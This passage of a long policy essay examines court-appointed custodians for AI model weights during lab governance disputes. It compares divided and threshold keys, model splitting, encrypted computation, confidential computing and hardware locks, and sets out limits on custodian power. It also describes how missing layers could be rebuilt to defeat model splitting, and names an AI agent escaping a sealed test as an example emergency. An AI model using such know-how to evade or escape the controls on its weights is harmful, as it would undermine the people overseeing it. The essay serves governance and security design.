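Nexperia's European operations made the wafers and its Chinese operations turned most of them into finished chips, so the split hurt both sides and gave each a reason to negotiate. But a foreign data centre with a full copy of a lab's weights might need nothing more from the head office. If its local managers or government refused to obey an American court, they could keep running the model as long as they had working chips and a decrypted copy.

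For now the large American labs are less exposed to this than Nexperia was, because most of their engineers and much of their compute are in the United States. That could change if they build more abroad. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway.

Transferring votes would also give a court appointee less control at an AI lab than it did at Nexperia. Nexperia's European managers had brought the case and were willing to work with the appointees, so a new majority at the shareholders' meeting gave the appointees secure control of the European business. An administrator at OpenAI could take over the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but the engineers would still have their logins and could threaten to leave, as they did in November 2023.

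Time would also be a bigger problem for an AI lab. Nexperia sells chips whose designs stay useful for years, so an administrator can spend 13 months on a dispute and still have much the same products to sell. At OpenAI's recent pace, a lab would be due about seven new models in that time, and someone would have to decide whether to train each one.

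## Can divided keys let a custodian block a model's use without being able to use it?

Divided keys can do this if the model is in storage. Engineers can encrypt the weights so that decrypting them requires two halves of a key, one held by the custodian and the other by the lab. Either side can then refuse access, and neither can run the model alone. The appointees at FTX and Nexperia were in nearly the opposite position, with wide authority and little practical control.

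A model that is already answering customers is much harder to control with divided keys. Several techniques extend shared control to a running model, but the most secure ones make it far too slow, and the faster ones are less secure or depend on immature hardware.

### A key in two parts

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can practically unscramble it without the key, which is a long random number. Keys are commonly 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 different keys but takes up only 32 bytes. A custodian with half of such a key can therefore control access to a 2-terabyte model without storing any weights.

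In a simplified version, keys are whole numbers from 0 to 16, and sums wrap around at 17 the way hours wrap around at 12. The custodian and the lab each pick a number at random, say 9 and 15. Their sum, 24, wraps around to 7, so the key is 7. Someone who steals the custodian's 9 learns nothing about the key, because the lab's number could be anything from 0 to 16, and each would give a different key. More computing power wouldn't help. Two random 256-bit numbers work the same way.

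The scheme is weakest during encryption, when some machine has to add the two numbers and so briefly holds the whole key. Both sides should inspect that machine beforehand and watch someone wipe it afterwards. Engineers then check that the two halves open the file, compare its hash with the one filed with the court, and delete every readable copy they know of. The lab can ignore the custodian until those copies are gone, but after that nobody can open the model again if either side loses its half.

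In a governance dispute, it may also be unclear who should hold the lab's half. If the chief executive's side gets it, that side and the custodian could run the model together without the board. A judge could instead divide the key into three random numbers, one for the custodian and one for each faction. But then any of the three could permanently block access by losing the laptop that stores its number.

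### Any two out of three

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme, a way to split a secret so that some of the holders can recover it without the rest. His scheme relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Take the secret 7 and keep the arithmetic that wraps around at 17. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The secret is the value at x = 0, and each holder gets the value at another point:

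- The first holder gets f(1) = 12.
- The second gets f(2) = 17, which wraps around to 0.
- The third gets f(3) = 22, which wraps around to 5.

Any two holders can work backwards to 7. From the first share to the second, the value goes from 12 to 0, a change of −12, which equals 5 when numbers wrap around at 17. The slope is therefore 5, and one step back from 12 gives 7. The second and third shares, 0 and 5, also give a slope of 5, and two steps back from 0 give −10, which equals 7. From the first share to the third, the value changes by −7, which equals 10, over two steps. The slope is again 5, and one step back from 12 gives 7.

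The first holder alone can't narrow down the secret. It could be 0 with a slope of 12, or 1 with a slope of 11, and so on through all 17 possibilities. To require three holders instead of two, the scheme uses a curve with a squared term, which takes three points to determine. A real version replaces 17 with a prime larger than any 256-bit key, and each share is about as long as the key.

The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret, which helps when a court replaces a custodian. If they add 3x to the line above, the shares become 15, 6 and 14, but the value at zero is still 7. Someone who combines the old share 12 with the new share 6 gets 1 instead of 7. Two old shares still recover the secret, so everyone has to delete their old share.

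### Misuse against deadlock

The number of holders required to open the model is a compromise, because a low number lets a few dishonest holders open it, while a high number means a few absences can prevent anyone from opening it.

Suppose there are five holders. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to help misuse the model, and separately a 10% chance of being unavailable, and no holder's behaviour affects another's. If opening the model takes three holders, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

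10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. The chance of deadlock is the same, because it takes three missing holders to leave too few.

| Holders needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% figures are made up, and the calculation favors the scheme by ignoring that corrupt holders can also refuse to cooperate when the court wants the AI model unlocked. If they always refuse, each holder has a 19% chance of not helping, and the chance of deadlock when three holders are needed rises to about 5%.

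The assumption that holders act independently matters more. If one authority appoints all five holders, it may choose five people who will do as it says. Even a 2% chance of this puts the risk of misuse at 2% or more, whatever the threshold. Requiring all five holders would then be at least 2,000 times riskier than the table suggests. A similar problem arises if all five work at the same law firm or keep their shares in the same brand of password manager. Absences can be linked too. After what happened at Nexperia, a second court could plausibly order every holder in its country not to take part.

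Different bodies should therefore choose the holders, who should keep their shares in different places. For example, each faction could name one holder, and three unconnected institutions could name the others. A faction's nominee is much more than 10% likely to favour that faction, but would still need help from two of the three outsiders.

Under this arrangement, a custodian with one of the five shares couldn't block anything, because the other four holders could open the model without them. To give the custodian a veto, the judge could combine the two methods by dividing the key in half and splitting the lab's half among five people, any three of whom could recover it. The custodian's half also needs a backup, because otherwise there is a 10% chance that one person's absence causes deadlock. If any two of three people on the custodian's side can recover their half, and the same 10% figures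 apply, the whole arrangement has about a 3.6% chance of deadlock and a 0.02% chance of misuse.

### Bitcoin that nobody could open

A lost key may cause a permanent deadlock, unlike a key holder's temporary absence. The Canadian crypto exchange QuadrigaCX shut down in January 2019 after the sudden death of Gerald Cotten, its chief executive and only director. He was believed to be the only person with the passcodes to the company's offline "cold" wallets, which were thought to hold about C$190 million in cryptocurrency.

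On 5 February the Nova Scotia Supreme Court protected the company from its creditors and appointed the accounting firm Ernst & Young as monitor. The court also decided that the monitor would keep the remaining coins in its own cold wallet. The next day, about 104 bitcoin went from the company's online wallets to its old cold wallets, which nobody could open. Management blamed a "platform setting error" that made the transfer automatic, according to Global News' *Court monitor determines QuadrigaCX’s inadvertent transfer due to ‘platform setting error’*. Global News had earlier reported the bitcoin's value as C$468,675, which was just over half of the cryptocurrency the company could still reach. The rest arrived in the monitor's wallet on 14 February.

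The monitor was already in office, but Ernst & Young's *Third Report of the Monitor* (2019) says the company made the transfer. It also says the six known bitcoin wallets had contained nothing else at the time, so the fortune people thought was locked inside them wasn't there. Cotten had also been a single point of failure for the customer database, which was in an Amazon cloud account in his own name. Amazon would not open the account on his widow's consent alone, so Ernst & Young asked the court for an order.

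In August 2019 the Official Committee of Affected Users (2019), which represented the exchange's customers, decided not to sue over the transfer. Its reasons included the cost of a lawsuit relative to the sum at stake and the lack of any sign that someone had meant harm. On 16 December 2022, someone began moving the bitcoin out of the locked wallets. According to Miller Thomson (2025), the customers' law firm, the official search had never found the keys, and Ernst & Young confirmed that it had not made the transfers.

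A key can be lost to the people entitled to it while someone else still has a copy. If this happened with model weights, the lab would lose its model and an unknown person could run it. A custodian can reduce the risk of losing the model by rehearsing the recovery before anyone deletes the readable copies. If recovery requires three of five key holders, each of the ten possible groups of three should open a test file. Engineers should also switch off automatic jobs that move or re-encrypt files, because QuadrigaCX lost its bitcoin through an automatic transfer.

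### After the holders release the key

A divided key cannot block the use of unencrypted copies made earlier, and it gives the custodian little control over a model already in service. Machines serving the model hold the decrypted weights in their chips' memory, so after the custodian withdraws consent they keep running it until somebody restarts them. In the meantime, an administrator may be able to copy the weights out of memory. Divided keys are therefore best suited to models that nobody needs to run during the dispute, such as unreleased models, retired models and old checkpoints.

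The holders also cannot take back a key once someone has seen it. If they release it so that the lab can run a safety test, an engineer could copy the 32-byte key or save the decrypted weights, then use the model for something else. Encrypting the official file under a new key afterwards would not affect what the engineer copied.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, describes a system that won't run until several people enter their passwords as perhaps the simplest form of shared control. It treats shutdown as a separate matter. Some systems might require everyone to agree to a shutdown, while others could let any one person order it. A custodian would want the model to need several approvals to start but only one objection to stop. A divided key provides only the approval requirement, so the custodian also needs some continuing role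 in the computation to be able to stop the model.

| Method | What the custodian holds | What happens if the custodian withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Part of the key to a stored file | No new machine can load the model, but running machines continue |
| Model splitting | Some of the model's layers | The model stops at once |
| Secure multi-party computation | A random share of every weight | The model stops at once |
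| Homomorphic encryption | Part of the key to the answers | Nobody can read any more answers |
| Confidential computing | Approval of the program and the chip | The chip can't load the weights again |
| Model locking | Permission to move weights off approved chips | The lab can still run the model on those chips |

### Splitting the model itself

A large model passes its input through a series of layers, each working on the previous one's output. In model splitting, the lab runs some of these layers and the custodian runs the others. Neither can get an answer alone, and the custodian can stop the model by switching off their own machines.

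The protection depends on how hard the missing layers are to replace. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this at DeepMind on image-recognition and game-playing models. They trained a model, reset one part of it to random numbers, and measured how much retraining it took to restore the original performance. They assumed the attacker had all the training data and every weight outside the missing part, which is roughly what a lab in a dispute with its custodian would have.

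Fully restoring either image model took about 40% of its original training compute, but partial recovery often took much less. The game-playing models were harder to restore. The number of missing weights made little difference, so holding a larger part wouldn't necessarily make a custodian safer. Martic and colleagues thought much faster retraining methods probably exist, so 40% is an upper limit on the protection.

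Later work supports that caution. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) looks at training language models on cheap rented machines that can disappear without warning. When a block of layers was lost, the researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the blocks on either side and continued training. This worked on models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and when failures weren't too frequent, it was faster overall than going back to saved checkpoints. A faction without the custodian's layers could try the same method, though the paper isn't about theft.

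Averaging did not work for the first and last blocks, which function differently from the middle ones and have only one neighbour. Blagoev and colleagues could replace those only by training the model differently from the start. A custodian should therefore probably ask for the first or last layers. Even so, a cost of 40% would deter an outside thief much more than a leading lab, which already has the data, engineers and compute.

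*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, designed to stop someone who steals different parts of the model at different times. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies by 4, so together they multiply by 12. If the owners double the first number and halve the second, the layers multiply by 6 and 2, which still makes 12. But a thief who combines the old first layer with the new second layer has 3 and 2, which make only 6, so the answer is wrong. The paper's method changes the layers in this way using large random grids of numbers, then discards the grids.

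The researchers tested the method on two language models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds increased response time by 3% and chip memory use by 10%. Combining parts from different times into a working model took at least 60% of the training text needed to train one from scratch.

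These overheads are low enough for commercial use, although both models are tiny by current standards. The security assumptions fit a custodianship less well. Long and colleagues assume a large network of volunteers in which any attacker controls only a few machines, whereas a lab would permanently control most of its own model and would need to replace only the custodian's part. The changing numbers would still help against an outsider who copied the lab's layers in March and the custodian's in April.

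The custodian would also have to run machines day and night, because every answer the model gives passes through them. A court-appointed accountant would need a technical team and a data centre, and an outage on the custodian's side would stop the service. *ARCHES* warns that if people who share control shut down their parts too often, the system becomes useless and not worth sharing.

### Computing on numbers nobody can read

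Two cryptographic methods come closest to the ideal, because they let people use a model without any machine holding readable weights.

Secure multi-party computation keeps each weight split into random shares while the model runs. For example, if numbers wrap around at 17, two sides could hold a weight of 5 as the shares 12 and 10. To multiply the weight by 3, each side multiplies its own share by 3, which gives 36 and 30, or 2 and 13 after wrapping around. These add up to the correct answer, 15, and neither side has seen the 5. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the sides have to exchange messages, and a large model needs an enormous number of multiplications.

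With homomorphic encryption, one machine does all the arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer. If the custodian and the lab each hold half of the key, both must agree before anyone can read an answer.

The obstacle is the extra computation, which Martic and colleagues (2018) put at more than 24 times the normal amount for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of about 100 times for the best encrypted deep learning, based on studies from 2019 to 2023. Current methods may well be faster.

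They would have to be much faster to run a commercial service. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A hundredfold increase would bring that to $240 billion, and even a tenfold increase would bring it above the company's revenue for the period. But a court might accept the delay for an occasional test of a locked-up model. At a hundredfold slowdown, a one-hour test would take a little over four days.

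### Trusting the chip

Confidential computing is much faster because the chip works on decrypted numbers inside a protected area, often called an enclave, that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also produces a signed statement of which program it is running. The custodian and the lab can agree on a program and set up their keys to be released only to a chip running it.

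This would partly solve the problem of what happens after a key is released. The approved program could be one that answers customers through the existing safety filters but cannot train the model or export its weights. No engineer would see the key. But the approval would cover the program rather than the purpose it is used for, so someone could still get the model's help with a cyberattack if the filters let the request through.

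Anthropic took part in a small trial of this kind of shared control with the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. In the trial, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions to test it. An enclave hid the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. Once both were loaded, the test took less than two hours.

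The trial used GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, and public questions, so neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be more than 600 times larger. The trial is good evidence that a government body and a lab can agree on rules and enforce them on a small model, but it provides little evidence about whether the hardware could protect a leading one.

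Reuel and colleagues found that protected areas were widely used on ordinary processors but not on AI chips, where NVIDIA's H100 was the main example. Most versions at the time couldn't protect a computation spread over several AI chips, which is how large models run. Researchers had found many potential weaknesses in the versions for ordinary processors, and the ones for AI chips had received little independent testing. Thiergart and colleagues also found gaps in NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. The custodian would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose signature is the only evidence of what the chip is running.

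### Locks built into the hardware

Model locking would place a secure processor beside each AI chip used to train the model. The processor would encrypt any weights leaving the chip, making them unusable on other machines until an outside body provided a key. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss this as a way to make labs get permission before they release a powerful model. They also suggest that several parties might have to authorise a release jointly, which would be a threshold scheme.

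A lock like this would work well against an engineer who takes a drive home or a director who wants to publish the weights. It wouldn't stop the faction that controls the approved machines from running the model on them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues list misuse by the original developer as the method's main weakness. This gap is serious in a governance dispute because the people under suspicion may be running the lab.

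The hardware doesn't exist in usable form yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the hardware needed one to five years of research, after which manufacturers would have to adapt their chips and labs would have to buy them. Nobody has published a measured running cost for a full system. According to Reuel and colleagues, casings that protect chips from physical attack are hard to combine with the cooling and fast connections that AI chips need, and there is little evidence of how well the casings work in practice.

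A judge with a day to respond to an emergency could order a lab to encrypt its stored models under a divided key. Every other method here requires special software or hardware that the lab would have to install before the dispute. A lab might agree to install it for its own reasons. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that a company could share control of a model with an outside party to prove that it follows a law or norm, because the outsider would then know how and when the company uses the model. Sharing control from the start of training would also give fewer people a chance to make a readable copy.

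## Would the custodian become a new centre of power, and what limits would prevent it?

A custodian would gain real power over a lab, because blocking the use of a model helps one side of the dispute and hurts the other. The ordinary rules for receivers and liquidators work fairly well against a greedy or partisan custodian, but they work badly when a government wants the model or when the judge can't tell a safety repair from sabotage.

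The case against custody has five premises:

1. Whoever can block the use of a model can bargain over it.
2. Delay favours one side, so even a neutral block takes sides.
3. The custodian learns the lab's secrets while protecting them.
4. Custody gives the appointing authority, a government or an intruder a single target.
5. Emergencies enlarge the job, and the extra powers tend to stay.

If all five are true, the court would replace two factions that check each other with one official neither chose. Dividing the keys would keep the custodian from running a model alone, but the custodian could still refuse to let anyone else run it.

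### The Pentagon's quarrel with a refusal

In 2026 the US government showed how much a power to refuse can matter. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic would not drop the two restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on 24 February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence,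 to make Anthropic provide its models without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

Two courts have since ruled on the label, under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

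The technical facts of the Claude dispute matter for a custodian. Once the department has a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see how anyone uses it, so the company could not technically enforce its two restrictions. The government produced no evidence against this in Lin's court, and its lawyers shifted from the risk that Anthropic would shut Claude down during an operation to the risk that it would supply a "poisoned" replacement. The majority in Washington also considered future versions. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they said that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. They did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate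 a product to deny its function.

A custodian could have the same kind of power without touching the model in service, because under an operating freeze the custodian has a say in whether customers get the next version. On the majority's reading, that might make the custodian a supply chain risk, and the court's attempt to protect the lab could lead to the loss of its military business.

The dispute doesn't show that Washington would seize a lab's weights, since the department was bargaining over contract terms and then refused to buy. But in one meeting Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic because it was dangerous and to conscript it because it was essential. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May government lawyers were defending the exclusion by arguing that Anthropic might shut off its technology, while officials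 looked for ways to adopt its Mythos model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. It fits better with the government wanting the technology and objecting to anyone being able to refuse it.

### What a refusal is worth

Even an honest custodian could use the role to bargain. One with strong views on AI safety could approve repairs slowly until the lab adopted a policy they liked. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so managers at a lab of that size might concede a lot to avoid a day's delay.

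Receivership law tries to prevent this by keeping the appointee neutral. Under California's court rules, a receiver is the court's agent and holds the property for the court, not for either party. The side that proposes a receiver is barred from agreeing with that person beforehand on how to run the receivership or what to charge. These rules can't remove an appointee's opinions, and most people who know enough to guard an AI model have a view on whether the labs are moving too fast. Officials under pressure can also take on conflicting roles. A regulation in Hegseth's department required its intelligence under secretary to assess supply chain risks, but the assessment of Anthropic came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with the company at the time.

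Pay gives the custodian another reason to prolong or expand the job. In 2013 a federal judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple after an antitrust judgment over e-book prices. He charged $1,100 an hour, and Apple complained that he had billed $138,432 for his first two weeks and was going beyond his task. The appeals court left him in place but read his powers narrowly. English courts may also consider the value of the property when they set a provisional liquidator's pay, which makes little sense for a lab. Investors valued OpenAI at $80 billion in 2023, and even 0.1% of that would be $80 million. A fixed monthly fee would be better, although the custodian would still earn more from a longer case. A single fee for the whole job would remove that incentive, but the custodian might then do as little as possible.

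If the custodian causes a loss, the injured side may recover little. Courts usually make receivers post a bond, but a bond of $50 million would cover only about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue. American courts generally shield receivers from personal liability for acts that their appointment order authorises. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1881, anyone who wants to sue a receiver has usually needed permission from the appointing court.

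A neutral custodian would have authority over the weights but little to lose from using it badly. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, uses the phrase "authority without consequence" for a similar problem, in which AI developers control how a bank or hospital uses their models without answering for the results. Wang would give the final say to whoever bears those results. In a governance dispute, both factions bear them, so neither is neutral enough to be the custodian. The law sensibly prefers a neutral person with little to lose to a person with a stake who isn't neutral.

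A judge can still reduce the custodian's bargaining power by limiting what the custodian can block and ensuring that a refusal can be overridden within a day. The order could let staff carry out listed repairs without the custodian's consent, require the custodian to explain any refusal within hours, and let a backup holder release the custodian's part of the key if the judge approves.

### Who gains from waiting

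The Pentagon case also shows how interim decisions favour one side. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the case. In the order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might suffer losses it could not recover even if it won. But they gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

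Although the court hurried the case, it did not rule until 170 days after that order. A lab working at OpenAI's recent pace would miss about three new models during an operating freeze of that length.

Insolvency law's main safeguard is the applicant's cross-undertaking, a promise to pay for losses caused by a freeze if it proves unjustified. This can compensate shareholders who wanted to keep training, but it is less useful when a judge refuses a freeze. If the lab then publishes its weights, the charity that wanted to stop it has no loss that anyone can value in money.

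Insolvency orders also usually give the parties "liberty to apply", which lets them return to court at short notice to have the terms changed, though this helps the side with more lawyers. A stronger measure would be to end the freeze if the side that asked for it misses a deadline in the main case, since that side may be content to wait. A judge could also let a training run finish and then lock the result under the divided keys, so that neither side can use it during the dispute and the winner doesn't lose months of training. But this would create a new and possibly more dangerous model before anyone had decided whether it should exist.

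### What the custodian would know

To protect the weights, a custodian must list every copy, every administrator and every weak point. That list would be very useful to a thief. The custodian would also see unreleased models, supply contracts and resignation letters, and would know before investors if the next model was late. That knowledge would be worth money once the lab's shares traded publicly.

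Courts can forbid an appointee to use or disclose what they learn and can bar them from working for a rival afterwards, but the appointee will still have the knowledge. A long bar also reduces the number of people willing to serve, since a security engineer who guards one lab for three months may not want to be barred from working for the others for two years. Limiting what the custodian sees is more practical, because checking hashes and access logs doesn't require reading research notes.

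California requires receivers to send the parties monthly reports on events, finances and fees. At an AI lab, a full report would tell each faction what the other was doing and could reveal security weaknesses to every reader. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes two levels of disclosure that would suit a court. A supervisor reads the whole record of each important decision, while the public learns that the decision happened, who made it and whether anyone challenged it. Whoever withholds anything from the public summary must give a reason and a time limit. The losing faction would still have to trust that the sealed part was accurate, which is a good reason for the judge, rather than the custodian, to choose the auditor.

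### One target for governments and thieves

Splitting the key protects against much of the danger from outside, because a thief who steals the custodian's half can't unlock the model with that half alone. It offers less protection against the authority that appoints the custodian. If one judge or official can replace the custodian overnight, that person also controls the custodian's half of the key.

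Writers on escrow, in which a third party holds property until agreed conditions are met, have dealt with similar problems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. One of its ideas, which the paper calls speculative, is for the United States to put money or computing resources in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its word. The paper identifies three difficulties with this.

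A faction at a lab could wait for the custodianship to end and then release the model, just as a country could behave well until it got its property back and then attack. But a governance dispute ends when the court decides who is in charge, and the winner is then entitled to the model. The risk of a faction waiting is a serious problem only if the custodian is also meant to protect the public from the winner. That would be permanent regulation, which is the wrong job for a temporary court officer.

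The amount is also hard to set. It has to be large enough to deter but small enough to be politically possible, and a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. A custodian's bond has a similar problem, because it may be small compared with what a buyer would pay for a secret copy of the weights.

Finally, a country with powerful AI might take its property back by force. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest suggest that the holder destroy the property as soon as it notices an attack, so that the attacker has to strike two targets at once. This would be a bad choice for a custodian of weights, because someone who can destroy a model has more power than someone who can only withhold it, and a false alarm would cause a permanent loss. The custodian could instead erase their own part of the key while a backup holder elsewhere keeps a copy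 of it. A raid on the custodian's office would then yield nothing, and the court could still recover the model.

Patell and Guest also suggest that the United States could keep chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize the chips if the United States broke its promise. After Nexperia, a lab could reasonably worry that a host might seize them for other reasons.

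*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national scheme for tracing AI agents to the people responsible for them, which instead divides the information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who each registered person is, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. Some of the researchers work for bodies involved in the scheme, and they acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can defeat it. The division would still create a paper trail, because the state has to make a separate demand of each agency.

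A judge could place parts of the custodian's key with institutions that answer to different authorities. But a record of a demand for the key is useful only if someone is allowed to talk about it, and American officials can sometimes get orders that forbid the recipient to disclose them. Using holders in several countries would make a secret demand harder, but it would also give several governments a chance to block the model.

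He and colleagues say designers should ask whether private companies or the state pose the greater threat before choosing who holds an escrow. The Pentagon dispute produced strong arguments for both answers. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the Washington case, thinks the company is the greater risk. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a firm can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who decide how to fight wars should answer to voters. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in that case, was more worried about the government. She thought that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Thayer's argument is a good one about who should command an army, but it is a much weaker reason to let officials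 punish a supplier that openly declines to sell.

The factions in a lab's governance dispute are a more immediate danger than the state because they already have logins, but custody could increase the danger from the state. Anthropic had the money and motive to fight the Pentagon in two courts, whereas a custodian on a fixed fee has neither and might find it easier to hand over what an official asks for and tell the judge later. Both factions should therefore keep the right to oppose a government demand, and the lab should pay for a lawyer to do it. If a valid statute compels disclosure, a court order cannot prevent it.

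### How an emergency becomes permanent

The Pentagon sent Anthropic the supporting documents on 19 March, about two weeks after excluding it. Anthropic replied, and in June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The appeals court held that any error in failing to give notice before the exclusion was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. Lin, applying the other law, found no urgency that excused the government from hearing the company beforehand. The exclusion that the appeals court upheld was still in force in November, eight months after the department declared it urgent.

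Custodians can acquire powers in the same way. An administrator who starts by voting shares can end up looking for investors, as at Nexperia, and each step may be reasonable given the one before. At a lab, the custodian might stop one dangerous experiment, then review all experiments, then decide which research is safe enough to continue, at which point it would be running the lab's safety policy.

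Receivership law limits appointees by making them return to court. In California, if a judge appoints a receiver without notice to the other side, a hearing on whether to confirm the appointment must normally follow within 15 days, or 22 with good cause. An expiry date would also bring the custodian back to court, but judges can extend it, and a custodian who has found real problems will usually have a good argument for more time. It would help to bar judges from expanding a custodian's powers at the same hearing where they extend the appointment.

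A court that sets an expiry date for the custodianship must also decide what happens afterward. The managers in office have a reason to drag the case out if control returns to them, as does the other side if everything stays locked.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. A court order could likewise define some emergencies beforehand, such as an AI agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, and specify the response, so that the custodian has less to improvise. The order wouldn't cover unforeseen emergencies, which are the most likely to expand the custodian's role.

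### When the judge can't follow the evidence

All of these safeguards depend on a judge who can tell whether the custodian is right. A judge can spot an inflated bill fairly easily, but will have much more trouble when engineers disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

Much of what Judge Lin knew about how the Pentagon runs Claude came from an Anthropic executive's sworn statement, which the government did not contradict. She also had five months to decide. In a dispute inside a lab, engineers on the two sides would contradict each other under oath, and the judge might have a day to decide.

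American judges can appoint their own experts, but they can rely on them only within limits. In 1997 the judge in a government case against Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master, to make findings on whether Microsoft had unlawfully tied its web browser to Windows 95. The appeals court ended the arrangement the next year because deciding the central issues was the judge's own job. An expert on a lab's models could likewise advise the judge but should not decide the central issues.

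Finding the expert would be difficult too. Many of the people who could test a frontier model have worked for a leading lab, own shares in one or compete with one. Two honest experts may also disagree. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. If checking a claim takes two weeks and the judge has 24 hours, the ruling will be partly a guess, so the order should favour reversible acts.

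### An illustrative order

The terms below are an illustration. No court has used them, and every number is open to argument. They assume an operating freeze.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Assets covered | The models in an attached list of hashes, every copy, checkpoint or altered version of them, and the keys, accounts and machines that give access. The order binds each company in the group and the named cloud suppliers. |
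| Prohibited acts | Nobody may delete, publish, sell or license the weights, copy them beyond listed machines, or start new training or internal experiments. The custodian may run a model only for tests that the judge has approved. |
| Protective acts | Without asking, staff may install security patches, cancel credentials, back up files to listed storage, pay wages and suppliers, and stop agents that exceed their limits. The custodian may block a narrow class of harmful requests for 72 hours. Whoever acts records the reason first, or within an hour if there is no time. |
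| Exceptions | A named engineer files the request, with the evidence and a way to undo the act. Each faction has 6 hours to reply. If both agree, the custodian approves. If they disagree, the court's expert reports within 18 hours of the request and a judge on call rules within 24. |
| No ruling in time | A reversible act that makes the service safer goes ahead for 72 hours, once. Everything else waits. |
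| Divided keys | For stored models, the custodian's side holds one half of the key and the lab's side the other. Several people share each half, so that one absence doesn't block access. The judge can order a backup holder to release the custodian's half. |
| Audit | An auditor chosen by the judge checks the hashes weekly and the custodian's log monthly. Both factions get a summary, and the technical details stay under seal. The custodian rehearses a shutdown and a key recovery in the first week. |
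| Government demands | The custodian hands over nothing without a court order. They tell the judge and both factions about any demand within 4 hours, or only the judge if the law forbids more. The lab pays for a lawyer to oppose it. |
| Pay and security | The judge sets a fixed fee. The custodian posts a bond, owns no shares in any AI lab or supplier, and works for none of them for two years afterwards. The applicant gives a cross-undertaking. |
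| Expiry | The appointment ends after 30 days. After a hearing, the judge may renew it twice, but not widen it. |
| Handover | Within 48 hours of the final decision, the custodian transfers access to whoever the judge names, wipes their own devices in front of the auditor and swears that they kept no copy. If the case is still open on day 90, the court takes the half-key and existing services continue. |

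The first-week rehearsal follows Rosenbacke and colleagues' point that a stop nobody has used or tested is only a claim. Their paper also influenced the requirement to record a reason before acting, because a reason added afterwards may show only that someone listened to an objection too late for it to change anything.

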